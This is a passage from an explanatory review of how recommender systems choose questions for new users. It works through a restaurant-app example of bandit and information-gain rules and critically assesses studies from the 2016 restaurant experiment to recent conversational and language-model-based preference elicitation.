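It does need reliable answers. Under the threshold model with a noise variance of 1, the visitor would have a 69% chance of saying yes to B, 47% to the canteen and 57% to D. A rule that looked for an even split would choose the canteen. But a restaurant with a zero vector would split the answers exactly 50:50 and reveal nothing about the visitor's tastes, since its answers are pure noise. Information gain avoids this mistake because it excludes unpredictability that comes from noise.

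The table compares the rules for the app's second question.

| Rule | What it compares | B | C | D | Asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Predicted affinity, m | 0.84 | −0.12 | 0.40 | B |
| Random | Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% | Any |
| Maximum variance | s² | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | D |
| Largest item vector | Length of v | 2.24 | 1.41 | 2.00 | B |
| Smallest item vector | Length of v | 2.24 | 1.41 | 2.00 | C |
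| UCB | m + s | 2.18 | 0.98 | 2.40 | D |
| Thompson sampling | Share of draws won | 57% | 12% | 31% | Usually B |
| Information gain | ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²), in nats | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.80 | D |
| Even split | Probability of a yes | 69% | 47% | 57% | C |
| Value of information | Gain in the best affinity | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.45 | D |

UCB, information gain and value of information all rank the same question first. But UCB and information gain rank B above the canteen, even though an answer about the canteen would be worth more than twice as much as one about B.

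### Why use a bandit rule when a question earns nothing?

UCB and Thompson sampling come from the bandit problem, in which every choice pays a reward. But a visitor who says no to a restaurant on a screen hasn't eaten there, and only the list at the end affects dinner. That makes the interview look like a different problem, which researchers call pure exploration. Its yardstick is simple regret,

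r = μ* − μ(J)

where μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μ(J) that of the option J recommended at the end. Whatever happened along the way doesn't count.

Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are patients, so each wrong treatment does harm and the trial should keep cumulative regret low. A cosmetics company can test several formulas for a cream before selling one, and cares only about how good the final product is.

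They also proved that the two aims conflict. The tighter a method's guarantee on cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. UCB tries inferior options only about ln n times in n rounds, which is excellent for a gambler but leaves too little evidence to rule those options out with near certainty. Its simple regret can therefore shrink no faster than a power of n. If a method tries all options equally often and recommends the one with the best average, its simple regret shrinks exponentially. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a more selective method, Successive Rejects, which samples the surviving options equally and drops the worst one after each phase.

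The restaurant app illustrates the conflict. Suppose one restaurant has a predicted affinity of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its closest rival has an affinity of 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. UCB scores them 3.1 and 2.5, so the app asks about the first. A gambler would be right to choose that option, because it pays well every time. But in an interview it wastes a question, because the visitor will almost certainly say yes and the restaurant would have topped the list anyway.

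*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) argues that, in models where options share features, as on the restaurant map, a learner free to make poor choices while exploring needs fewer samples to reach a nearly optimal policy. The paper separates exploration from deployment, when the learner uses what it has found, and counts regret only during deployment.

The main defence of bandit rules is that the app only needs to get the top of the list right. Learning whether the visitor would dislike a restaurant slightly or intensely is no use if the app won't recommend it either way. Maximum variance and information gain can lead the app to ask about such distinctions, whereas with UCB and Thompson sampling it mostly asks about restaurants that could plausibly come first.

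The results of Bubeck and colleagues partly support this reply. Equal sampling does better only when there are many rounds. With a moderate number, especially when there are many options, UCB can leave a smaller simple regret because it soon concentrates on the best candidates. They conclude that little can be said about small numbers of rounds. Their guarantee for equal sampling requires at least as many rounds as options, so it doesn't apply to an app with five questions and a thousand restaurants. The theorem therefore gives no reason to either reject or prefer UCB at cold start.

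The reply is weaker once there is a map, because asking about an unpromising restaurant can then determine the order of the promising ones, as asking about the canteen does in the example. UCB does not account for this, because it scores each restaurant using only that restaurant's own mean and variance.

Another reply is that bad questions do harm because irrelevant items put people off, as Gao and colleagues point out. If each question also works as a small recommendation, an appealing one earns a real reward, and the bandit comparison becomes fairer.

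On balance, pure exploration describes the interview better, and the system should aim for the value of information because this favours only questions whose answers could change the final list. UCB is best treated as an approximation that needs less computation. It works well when the promising restaurants are also the uncertain ones, which is common in the first few questions, but gets worse as the estimate for a favourite restaurant becomes more certain. With so few questions, the theory doesn't establish how much this matters in practice, so it needs to be tested in experiments.

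### Asking for a choice between two

The rules so far produce absolute questions, such as "Do you like D?" A relative question, such as "Do you prefer D or B?", needs two restaurants. Picking the two with the highest scores works poorly because they are often alike. Suppose the town has a restaurant E at (1.9, 0.1), very close to D on the map. Its UCB score is 2.31, between D's 2.40 and B's 2.18, so this method would pair D with E. Because the two are so similar, the visitor's answer would provide only about 0.006 nats of information in the linear model, compared with 0.51 for a choice between D and B.

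In Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann's method, the app picks the first restaurant of the pair with one of the ordinary rules, updates its estimates as if the visitor had rejected it, and applies the rule again to pick the second. In the example, UCB picks D first. The imaginary rejection lowers the spice estimate from 0.2 to −0.36 and its variance from 1 to 0.2. E's score drops to 0.20 because it depends on the same taste for spice, while B's drops only to 1.28, so B becomes the second restaurant. The app discards the imaginary answer before asking the visitor the question.

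Pretending that the visitor didn't like the first restaurant makes the second the best guess for someone who really doesn't like the first. This produces a contrast without a separate measure of diversity, and it works with any rule that uses the posterior. It makes no difference with the largest-vector rule, because an imaginary answer doesn't change the length of an item's vector unless the model also changes the item vectors.

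A choice between two restaurants also doesn't show how much the visitor likes either of them. Somebody who hates spicy food would still have to pick between D and B, and might choose B because it is less spicy. If the app counts that as a yes to B and a no to D, its price estimate rises from 0.32 to 0.46, although the visitor has shown no liking for expensive restaurants.

The 2016 design therefore lets people answer "neither". The natural interpretation is a no to both restaurants. In the linear model, this lowers the spice estimate to −0.49 and the price estimate to 0.06, so the app moves away from both. But "neither" can also mean that the visitor doesn't know the places or can't decide, so an app that always treats it as dislike will sometimes learn something false.

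### When to stop

Most systems stop after a fixed number of questions, such as the fifteen ratings that MovieLens used to require. The recommender by Zou and colleagues stops at a preset limit or when only one candidate remains. In the linear Gaussian model, stopping once the uncertainty falls below a set level is barely more flexible, because the answers don't affect the variance. A visitor whose replies keep contradicting the predictions would get no extra questions.

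In Boutilier's formulation, the system stops when the best recommendation available now is worth at least as much as asking any further question, after subtracting a penalty for asking it. It is difficult to express a visitor's impatience in the same units as the value of a recommendation, but one way is to measure it as the risk that the visitor leaves. Suppose a visitor who leaves gets nothing, an affinity of 0. Asking about D raises the expected affinity from 0.84 to 1.29, so it is worthwhile unless more than about 35% of visitors would leave because of the question. If the answer about D matches the prediction, the better of the two remaining questions would add only 0.06, and the tolerable risk drops to about 7%.

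A real app would have to estimate that risk from its own drop-outs. The risk surely varies between people and grows as the interview goes on, but Boutilier assumes for simplicity that every question burdens the user equally. Looking only one question ahead can also end an interview too early, as in the ring example. Planning the full sequence is rarely practical, and no rule yet handles all these problems at once.

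The visitor can also stop at any moment. Bubeck and colleagues' model therefore requires a recommendation after every round, in case it is the last. The decision tree in the Yahoo patent can also make recommendations after each question, because each group it reaches already has a list of them. An app that can't know how long a visitor will stay is safest asking the most valuable question first.

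## How much do a few well-chosen questions help?

Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann report in the abstract of their 2016 paper that asking only two questions improved recommendations by 25% over a static model. That would be a large improvement for a few seconds of effort, which matters for an app whose visitors may soon leave. The figure comes from an experiment that combined search logs and a small survey with simulated newcomers, so how well it applies to real users depends on how much of the data came from real people.

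### The restaurant experiment

The team learned its map from the logs of 3,549 people who had searched for restaurants in Cambridge. The logs held 9,330 interactions with 289 restaurants, an average of fewer than three per person, and covered about 0.9% of the possible person-restaurant pairs.

The team also asked 28 participants to label ten restaurants each. But an interview can ask about any of the 289 restaurants, and scoring the final list requires knowing whether the newcomer likes each place on it. The team therefore generated the missing labels and built 50 simulated newcomers from the participants. The system questioned these newcomers, updated its estimates from their answers and ranked the restaurants again.

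The score was average precision at 10, which looks at the first ten places on the list and rewards putting liked restaurants near the top. In its usual form it is

AP@10 = [P(1) × l(1) + P(2) × l(2) + … + P(10) × l(10)] / min(10, L)

where l(k) is 1 if the user likes the restaurant in place k and 0 otherwise, P(k) is the share of the first k restaurants that the user likes, and L is the number of restaurants the user likes in all. Suppose the visitor likes three restaurants in town and the list puts them first, third and sixth. The score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. Moving the second of them from third place to second raises it to 0.83, while moving the last from sixth to fifth raises it only to 0.76.

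| What the system had to go on | AP@10 | Change from .584 | Share of the gap to a perfect score closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offline training, no questions | .217 | −63% | |
| Offline training, no questions | .584 | | |
| Two relative questions, lowest-scoring method | .684 | +17% | 24% |
| Two relative questions, middle method | .734 | +26% | 36% |
| Two relative questions, highest-scoring method | .780 | +34% | 47% |
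| Fifteen absolute questions | .975 | +67% | 94% |

The headline figure of 25% matches the middle of the three results for two questions. Learning from past diners added 0.367 to the score before the system had asked anything, and asking two questions added at most another 0.196. Fifteen questions brought the list close to perfect, but few unpaid newcomers would answer that many.

The choice of selection rule mattered less than the theory might suggest. The greedy rule tied with the bandit rules on absolute questions, and random choice tied with them for best on relative questions. According to the abstract, the experiments "highlight the benefit of bandit-based explore-exploit strategies". This is true in that the bandit rules were among the best for both kinds of question, but in each case a rule that needs no measure of uncertainty did just as well.

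Random choice may do well with pairs because two restaurants picked at random are seldom alike. The greedy rule's success with absolute questions fits the earlier observation that, at the start of an interview, promising restaurants also tend to be uncertain ones.

In a separate test on synthetic data, scores for newcomers with rare tastes started near zero, because a list made for the average past diner contained almost nothing they liked. Their scores recovered as they answered questions. An average score can therefore obscure large differences in how much an interview helps each person. It adds little for people with common tastes, who already get a decent list, but those with rare tastes may depend on the questions entirely.

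### When the answers come from the map

The 28 participants each labelled ten of the 289 restaurants, or about 3.5%. The team generated the remaining labels from the same embedding that the system starts with, so for most restaurants the embedding was almost bound to match the simulated new users' tastes.

This favours offline initialisation most of all. Unlike the system that scored .217, the one that scored .584 started with the map that had produced most of the correct answers. Some of that difference would surely remain with real diners, since people share tastes, but the experiment can't show how much.

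The effect on the 25% is less direct, because the system had the same map before and after the two questions. But generated labels also exaggerate how much one answer reveals about other restaurants. In the worked example, a yes to restaurant A reduced the variance of the prediction for B from 5 to 1.8, a fall of 64%. That calculation assumed that the map explained all of the visitor's tastes. Diners may also have a personal reaction to each restaurant that no axis captures, perhaps because they love the garden or had a row with the waiter. If that reaction has a variance of 2, the answer about A is less reliable evidence of the visitor's taste for high prices, and it gives no information about their personal reaction to B. The variance for B then falls from 7 to about 4.7, or only 33%.

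Generated labels also can't reflect needs that the map lacks, such as step-free access, so missing those needs could not lower the system's score. The near-perfect score after fifteen questions mostly shows that the method can locate a user on the map when the map fits that user.

The sample was also small. The 50 newcomers came from 28 people, so they were not 50 independent tests. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 28 people would have a standard error of almost 0.06. The differences between the three methods that ask two questions are about that size, although comparing the methods on the same newcomers removes some of the noise.

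The 25% is best read as the gain from two truthful answers when the map describes people's tastes well. With real diners, the absolute gain would probably be smaller, but the percentage gain could be larger or smaller because the starting list would probably be worse too. No live users answered the system's questions, so the result doesn't account for people getting bored, misreading a description or leaving halfway through. It shows that the method works under its own assumptions, which was worth knowing in 2016, but a restaurant app can't use it to predict how much its recommendations will improve.

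### Asking real users on YouTube

Two years after the restaurant study, its lead author helped to test a different system on real people. *Q&R* (Christakopoulou, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers had evaluated most earlier conversational recommenders on "semi-synthetic data", and cites the 2016 study as an example. The new system ran on YouTube, where it asked about topics because the catalogue of videos was too large and changed too quickly to ask about individual ones.

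The system makes two predictions in a single round of conversation. It first predicts which topics a user will want and shows a personalised list of 100. The user picks as many as they like or skips the screen. For each chosen topic, the system then predicts which videos the user will want to watch. Both predictions use recurrent neural networks, which process a viewing history one step at a time and keep a running summary of it.

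The team had no records of such conversations to learn from, so it built substitutes from ordinary viewing histories. The first network learned to predict the topic of the next video somebody watched. The second learned to predict the video itself from the earlier history and the correct topic. In offline tests, including the topic made the video predictions more than three times as accurate. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the tests always supplied the topic of the video the person was about to watch, and real users don't know so exactly what they will want next.

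The three-day live test of the topic screen compared the new topic list with YouTube's existing one. People who saw the new list selected 77.7% more topics and were 18% more likely to complete the screen. They also spent 4% more time watching videos afterwards.

These results come from real behaviour, which makes them stronger evidence than the restaurant study's scores. But both groups saw a list of topics, so the test measured the value of asking better questions rather than the value of asking any. The users were also not entirely new. They had been away for a while or had watched only a couple of videos, and the network used that short history to choose the topics. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the live results.

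The increase in topics selected is also weak evidence of how good the recommendations were, since a user can pick more topics merely because more of them look familiar. The 4% rise in watch time is more relevant, although people may watch longer for reasons other than satisfaction.

*Q&R* also reports that 1.23% more users opened notifications and that watch time on the homepage rose by 0.07%. Nobody answered a question in either test. The system guessed a topic and then picked videos for it, so these gains show only that splitting the prediction into two steps can help.

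### Simulated users checked against real ones

The YouTube Music study is a better test of simulation because Hsu and colleagues could compare their simulated new users with real ones. They trained the simulation on sign-up sessions in which real users had selected or skipped artists, and on what the same people played in the following weeks. The simulated users had tastes based on actual listening, and they could get frustrated and leave. The simulation still shared some of the recommender's assumptions because it used the same artist embeddings.

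The team first tested a rule that favours artists a new user is likely to select. In simulation, the rule increased selections by 1.36% (95% confidence interval −0.11% to 2.83%). In a live experiment with about 134,000 people, selections fell by 0.76% (interval −5.05% to 3.04%). After YouTube launched the rule, selections rose by 1.17% in logs from 500,000 users. The simulation was closer to the post-launch result than the live experiment was, but chance may have played a part, since all three intervals overlap and include zero.

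Next, the team tested how far the questions should range across different kinds of music. Meshi, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation for Music Recommendations*, give the rule for scoring an artist:

score = predicted probability of selection + λ × gain in coverage

The gain in coverage is high for an artist unlike those the user has already seen, so a larger λ gives more variety and a smaller one stays closer to the user's earlier choices. Hsu and colleagues simulated nine values of λ and tested three of them live. They then split the live data into three periods and treated each as a small experiment. Ranking the three values by number of selections gave a different order in each period, and only one matched the order in the full data. The simulation also matched the full data on selections, but it got the order wrong for the number of artists that users looked at before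 leaving.

The paper gives two conditions for trusting such a simulation. The training data must cover a reasonable variety of behaviour, and the new rule must not differ radically from those already in use. The 2016 study could meet neither condition, because nobody had yet used any of its rules to interview real diners.

The music experiments also show that gains are small once a service already asks sensible questions. In a live test, the best of three further models for predicting selections raised the rate at which newcomers selected artists by 2.06%, with an interval from 0.20% to 3.92%. That is a real improvement in how often newcomers answered the questions, but it doesn't show that they enjoyed the music that followed any more.

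### Language models as stand-ins for users

Researchers now often have a language model play the user. This costs less than recruiting people, and the model can answer questions on any topic in full sentences. *BED-LLM* (2025) tested questions about films on 200 written taste profiles. One language model answered as the person described, and another judged the recommendations. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) used simulated personas to test a system for choosing investment portfolios. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also used a language model to score how well responses matched users' preferences.

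The circularity of the restaurant study can recur in a different form when the same kind of model asks the questions and plays the user, because both may make the same assumptions about which tastes go together. *BED-LLM* reports a result that hints at this. Its careful method of choosing questions had the clearest advantage over simpler methods when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Perhaps a model can easily predict the answers of a copy of itself, however it chooses the questions.

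Simulated users also behave differently from people. *AutoSim* (2026) compared a language model with real users of a conversational search system. The model wrote polite, fully formed messages averaging 37.5 words, against 12.8 for real users. Given one real and one simulated message, a classifier could tell which was which 88% of the time. Telling the model to be terse, or showing it real messages to imitate, did not make its sessions much harder to detect, but changing the model's weights did. Even without that change, the model agreed with human assessors about which results were relevant. A simulation may therefore be good enough for grading a list of recommendations but still misrepresent the interview that produced it, because a visitor who types "somewhere cheap" gives the app much less information than a model that writes three helpful sentences.

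*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that developers who rely on such simulations may optimise their systems for the wrong behaviour. The study compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people, who took the simulated user's place in a standard benchmark of 165 tasks.

Published scores can be misleading even when they don't come from simulated users. In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) analysed real users' sessions with nine conversational recommenders. They found a "striking disconnect" between the users' reported satisfaction and the systems' scores in earlier papers. They still see a role for simulation, because recorded conversations can't show how a user would have replied to a different question.

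### Replaying answers that people really gave

A system can also be tested on recorded answers. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) divides each test user's real ratings into three parts. The recommender starts with a small first part, can ask about the second, and has to predict the third. The labels therefore come from users' ratings instead of the recommender's own map. But people mostly rate things they chose to try, so the records can't show how they would have answered about anything else.

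Surveys have fewer such gaps because everyone is asked much the same questions. *VISTA* (2026) used the answers of 848 people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The system could choose from 131 questions and predicted answers it had not seen. It achieved 43.5% of the possible gain in accuracy with one question and 70.1% with two. A standard adaptive test, allowed up to ten questions, never exceeded 40.8%.

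This is the best support for the idea behind the 2016 headline, since two real answers provided most of the possible gain. But it concerns opinions, not restaurants, and the result varied between surveys. On another data set, the two methods tied overall, and the standard test did better with only a few questions. Also, the respondents had answered an ordinary questionnaire, so the replay can't show whether they would have reacted differently to questions the system chose.

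### Interviews with people

The clearest recent test of adaptive questioning on people comes from *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 400 participants described a social media feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post, adapting its questions to their answers. The other half wrote a second description, following fixed instructions that covered the same points. The system built two feeds of real Bluesky posts for each participant, one from the first description and one from the interview or second description. Participants rated both feeds, which appeared in random order so that the layout did not reveal which was which.

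Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description and 23% had no preference. In the control group, which got fixed instructions instead, 33% preferred the second feed and 28% the first. The study needed this comparison because a second attempt might be better simply through practice. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but modest, and it suggests that adapting the questions helped more than just reminding people what to think about.

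Participants approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in the feed from their first description. The share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. These changes are much smaller than one might expect from the 2016 figures, but they come from people judging real content. Interviewed participants also rated the feed from their first description lower than the control group rated theirs, possibly because the interview had made them more demanding.

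Participants who were interviewed reported slightly less frustration and time pressure than those given fixed instructions, although some complained that the interviewer was slow. The participants earned $11 for about 40 minutes and could write at length, so their experience is weak evidence of how a new user willing to tap only five times would react.

A smaller study, *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025), had 30 people, mostly university students, try an interactive method on data sets of houses and cars. Most preferred its final recommendations to those of a rival method. Although they had volunteered to test a system that asks questions, five of the 30 asked for recommendations without answering any.

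For the restaurant app, the most useful experiment would randomly assign newcomers to no questions, a fixed set or an adaptive set, and then find out how much they enjoyed their dinners. Finding out is the hardest step because diners seldom report back. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) shows that a service can collect such evidence by matching MovieLens members' guesses about films with the ratings they entered later.

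## How do systems ask about features and in conversation?

So far the restaurant app has asked about one restaurant at a time. It could instead ask "Do you like seafood?" A visitor who has never eaten in town can answer that without reading a description of any restaurant, and the answer affects the app's predictions for every seafood restaurant.

*Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why such questions should speed up learning, using a news service as its example. First, a topic like "basketball" covers many articles, and these can be far apart on the map, as a match report and a piece about basketball shoes are. A system that learns only from articles may have to show many of them before it can tell that a reader follows the sport. Second, direct answers are less ambiguous than clicks, since a reader who opens a report on a game with LeBron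 James may only want the result.

In the linear model, though, a question isn't informative just because it covers many items. Zhang and colleagues place a feature at the weighted average of the items that have it. If restaurants B, C and D count as spicy, then "spicy food" is at (1.33, 0.33). After the visitor says yes to restaurant A, the predicted answer about spicy food has a variance of 1.8, compared with 4 for D. If both answers are equally noisy, the information gain is 0.51 nats for the feature and 0.80 for D. A feature's variance can never exceed the highest variance among its items.

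The main advantage of a feature question is that its answer is less noisy. Suppose again that diners have a personal reaction to each restaurant, with a variance of 2. This adds noise to an answer about D and cuts the information gain to 0.42 nats. When the visitor thinks about spicy food in general, the reactions to individual restaurants partly cancel out. The gain is 0.37 nats if three restaurants share the feature and 0.49 if thirty do, assuming the same average position. In this example, asking about the feature is more informative than asking about D once at least six restaurants share it.

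Features can also capture needs that are missing from the map. If the app records whether each restaurant has step-free access, it can ask users whether they need it and, if so, remove every restaurant without it.

### Adding questions to a bandit

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, ConUCB, adds occasional questions to LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm for options represented as vectors. In each round, ConUCB recommends one item from a set of candidates and records whether the user likes it. In some rounds, it first asks the user about one or more "key terms", which can be categories, topics or keywords.

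A function b(t), fixed in advance, sets how many questions the system has asked by round t. In the main experiments, b(t) was five times the logarithm of t, with the logarithm rounded down before multiplying. With natural logarithms, the system asks five questions in each of rounds 3, 8, 21 and 55, and its total reaches 30 by round 1,000. Asking five questions every 50 rounds led to much larger regret, even though it meant 100 questions over the same period. Early questions are worth more because every later recommendation benefits from the answers.

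ConUCB keeps two estimates of the user's taste vector. It calculates the first, θ̃, by regression on the answers about key terms alone. The second, θ, minimises

λ × sum of (rating − θ · x)² over the recommended items + (1 − λ) × (squared distance between θ and θ̃)

The second part works like a Gaussian prior centred on θ̃. Before any item feedback, recommendations depend entirely on the answers about features, but ratings come to dominate as they accumulate. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the answers put the visitor's taste for spice at 0.8. If the visitor then gives a rating of 0 to a restaurant with a spice value of 1, the estimate halves to 0.4. After four such ratings in total, it falls to 0.16.

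The system recommends the item with the highest upper confidence bound, which includes a bonus for the uncertainty in both estimates. It asks about the key term that would most reduce the expected squared error in its predictions for the current candidates. This rule ignores tastes that don't affect what the system can recommend now, but it gives every candidate equal weight, including those with no chance of ranking first.

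Zhang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and smaller terms, the regret after T rounds with a map of d dimensions is at most

√(dT log T) × [ (1 − √λ) × √(d + log T) + √λ × √(d log T) ]

For LinUCB, which asks no questions, the bracket is √(d log T). With 50 dimensions, a thousand rounds and λ = 0.5, asking questions reduces the bracket by 17%, from 18.6 to 15.4. A smaller λ would reduce it further, but another term in the full bound grows as λ shrinks. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging the Power of Conversations* that both bounds still grow at the same rate, d√T log T. A smaller worst-case bound is a better guarantee, but it doesn't show that the algorithm performs better in practice.

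Zhang and colleagues tested ConUCB in simulations on synthetic data, Yelp restaurant reviews and articles from the Chinese news service Toutiao. The Yelp data covered 1,998 users, 25,160 restaurants and 1,004 categories. ConUCB did best on all three data sets, and even a version that picked key terms at random beat both LinUCB and a bandit that asked about extra items.

This comparison is biased in favour of feature questions, because the bandit that asked about items chose ones the user would probably like, and these are often poor items to ask about. The answers about categories also came from a simulation, not real people. It calculated each answer as the average of the user's ratings for the items in the category, plus noise, which exactly matches the algorithm's assumptions.

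### Letting questions compete with recommendations

A fixed schedule takes no account of how the conversation is going. Li, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Seamlessly Unifying Attributes and Items*, therefore put features and items on the same map and treat them as options of one bandit. In their system, ConTS, a new user starts with the average taste vector of past users, as in the 2016 restaurant study. Each turn, the system uses Thompson sampling to draw a taste vector u from the posterior and gives every option x the score

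u · x + sum of (p · x) over the features p that the user has said they like

If a feature has the highest score, ConTS asks about it. If an item has the highest score, the system recommends the few top-scoring items. The system uses one calculation to decide whether to ask, what to ask and what to recommend. When the user says yes to a feature, the system removes every item that lacks it. The session ends when the user accepts a recommendation or reaches the maximum number of turns. In simulations with data from Yelp, the music site Last.fm and the video app Kuaishou, ConTS succeeded more often and in fewer turns than ConUCB.

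The score measures how much the user would like an option, so ConTS tends to ask about features the user is likely to say yes to. The random draw adds some exploration, but the score doesn't include how much an answer would change the recommendations. The filter is also strict, which suits a diner who has decided on seafood tonight but removes every noodle bar for someone who likes seafood as one of several foods.

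Zuo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Conversational Preference Elicitation with Bandit Feedback*, object that earlier conversational bandits don't count any loss from asking questions. ConUCB's regret includes only the losses from recommended items, so its 30 questions add nothing to it. In their own algorithm, Hier-UCB, each round either recommends an item or asks about a category, and both earn a reward. Asking about a category the user cares little for therefore counts as a loss.

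The team also checked ConUCB's averaging rule with a survey. Fifty-five people rated three categories (hotpot, fine dining and coffee) and then ten restaurants from each. In every category, the average restaurant rating was lower than the category's own rating. The average for the top 20% of restaurants was much closer to the category rating. People seem to judge a category by the places they like best. A visitor who says yes to seafood may love the two best seafood restaurants in town and be indifferent to the other thirty. ConUCB would still raise its estimate for a typical one. The survey was small, but no comparable evidence supported the averaging rule.

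Hier-UCB uses this finding to search first for the best category and then for the best item within it. Its regret guarantee depends on the number of categories plus the number of items in the best category, rather than the size of the catalogue. If a town's thousand restaurants fell into 25 equal categories, the relevant number would be 25 + 40 = 65, which is far below 1,000 but still far more than the five questions a new user will tolerate. The approach also assumes that the best category contains the best item, which is plausible given the survey but not guaranteed.

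### Choosing better key terms

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier algorithms leave some tastes unexplored because they choose key terms too cautiously. They propose two remedies, called CLiSK and CLiME, and a third that combines them.

Like ConUCB, CLiSK asks questions on a fixed schedule. Before each question, it shifts the vector of every key term by a random amount, then asks about the term it predicts the user will like most. In the paper's analogy, this is like asking about "dark comedy" instead of "comedy". Over many questions, the random shifts make the answers cover every direction on the map.

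The comparison with dark comedy understates how large the shifts are. The paper assumes that each key term's vector has length 1, but with the settings for its 50-dimensional synthetic data, a typical shift has a length of nearly 4. The question is then mostly about a random mixture of tastes, which no one could put into words. If an app asked about plain comedy but recorded the answer as one about the shifted vector, the recorded answer would be false.

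CLiME decides for itself when to ask. It uses the precision matrix to see how much it has learned about each direction of taste. In round t, it looks for directions with a precision below αt, where α sets how much to explore. For each one, it finds the key term closest to that direction and schedules

(αt − precision) / c₀²

questions about it, rounded up. The constant c₀ measures how closely the available terms match any direction the system might need.

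Suppose the app has recommended four restaurants that differ only in price. Its precision is 5 for the visitor's taste in prices but still the initial 1 for spice. With α = 0.5, the threshold in round 5 is 2.5. The precision for price is above the threshold and the precision for spice is 1.5 below it, so with c₀ = 1 the app schedules two questions about spicy food. If both precisions had been above the threshold, it would have asked nothing.

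Liu and colleagues prove that CLiME's regret grows no faster than √(dT log T), and CLiSK's no faster than √(dT log T) + d. These bounds improve on ConUCB's d√T log T by a factor of about √(d log T), which is roughly 21 for 50 dimensions and 6,000 rounds. They also prove that no algorithm asking at most one question per round can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(dT), so little room for improvement remains. Researchers already knew of a limit of the same order for bandits that ask no questions, so asking doesn't reduce how fast worst-case regret must grow.

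CLiME's bound requires c₀ to be close to 1, which means every possible direction must have a key term that nearly matches it. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild, but in 50 dimensions even c₀ = 0.9 would take more than a million billion terms, and their synthetic data has a thousand. With only one term per axis, c₀ falls to 1/√d. Since α has to be smaller than c₀², this brings back the factor of √d that the bound was supposed to remove. Liu and colleagues find much the same flaw in an earlier algorithm, whose proof treated a quantity that depends on d as a constant.

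In the experiments, all three algorithms had at least 14.6% lower regret than the best earlier method. The tests used synthetic data and records from MovieLens, Last.fm and Yelp, with 200 candidates in each of 6,000 rounds. CLiME asked most of its questions early, and the total grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The result is weak evidence about new users. At one dinner a night, 6,000 rounds would take the visitor more than 16 years. The simulations based on real records used the 200 most active users on each site, with tastes and answers that followed the linear model. CLiME's guarantee is also uninformative early on. For ten rounds on a ten-dimensional map with α = 0.5, its bound on regret exceeds 100 once its constants are included, although the largest possible regret is 20. The restaurant app can still use the idea of checking which tastes remain uncertain and asking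 only about those.

### Preferences about how to answer

An assistant built on a language model faces another kind of cold start, because it has no information about how a new user wants questions answered. The features here are things like technical detail, analogies and tone. Two people may ask the same medical question and need the same facts, but one wants clinical terms and the other wants plain words and reassurance. These preferences also change with the task. Someone who wants precise terminology while revising for an exam may want simple instructions in an emergency.

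In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can discover such preferences by asking. They paired 100 invented personas with problems from ten existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and everyday reasoning. Each persona had preferences about a few relevant features, weighted by importance. A simulated user answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Another language model graded how well the final answer matched each preference, and the score was the weighted average of these grades.

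Each of 21 models answered with no knowledge of the user (the "generic" answers), after asking up to five questions, and with the user's full list of preferences, which gives an "oracle" score. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29%), answers after asking matched the user's preferences worse than generic answers did. Each combination's result is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations in which asking made the answer worse may differ from 29%. Even the best combination closed only about 40% of the gap between the generic and oracle scores.

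The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. When the team forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, the fit improved on social and everyday reasoning but got worse on mathematics and science. The team suspects that models overcorrect, changing parts of an answer that were already fine.

Personalising also made the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of problems when given no preferences, 61.8% when given the full list of preferences, and 60.1% after asking about them. Adapting the answers therefore accounted for two-thirds of the loss, and the conversation for the rest. The models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rate may be different for current ones.

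### Learning how preferences go together

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, introduces CAPE, a system that uses a different form of the map of tastes. CAPE learns offline which preferences about answers go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.

CAPE trains on complete preference profiles of earlier users. For each feature, it fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts a user's preference from their preferences on the other features. With 15 features per task, each regression has 28 inputs, two for each of the other 14 features. One shows whether the user has answered a question about that feature, and the other gives the answer. Including the intercept, each regression has 29 coefficients, which comes to about 12,000 for the roughly 400 features in the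 study.

A new user's answers all start out blank. Each reply fills in two inputs, and CAPE recalculates the prediction and its uncertainty for every feature it hasn't asked about. Suppose users rate features from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral, and the regression for formal definitions gives conversational tone a weight of −0.6. A user who rates conversational tone at 1 gets a prediction of 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2 for formal definitions, and one who rates it at 5 gets 1.8. CAPE might then ask the first user about formal definitions and the second about humour. After the last question, it passes the complete predicted profile to a separate language model, which writes the response.

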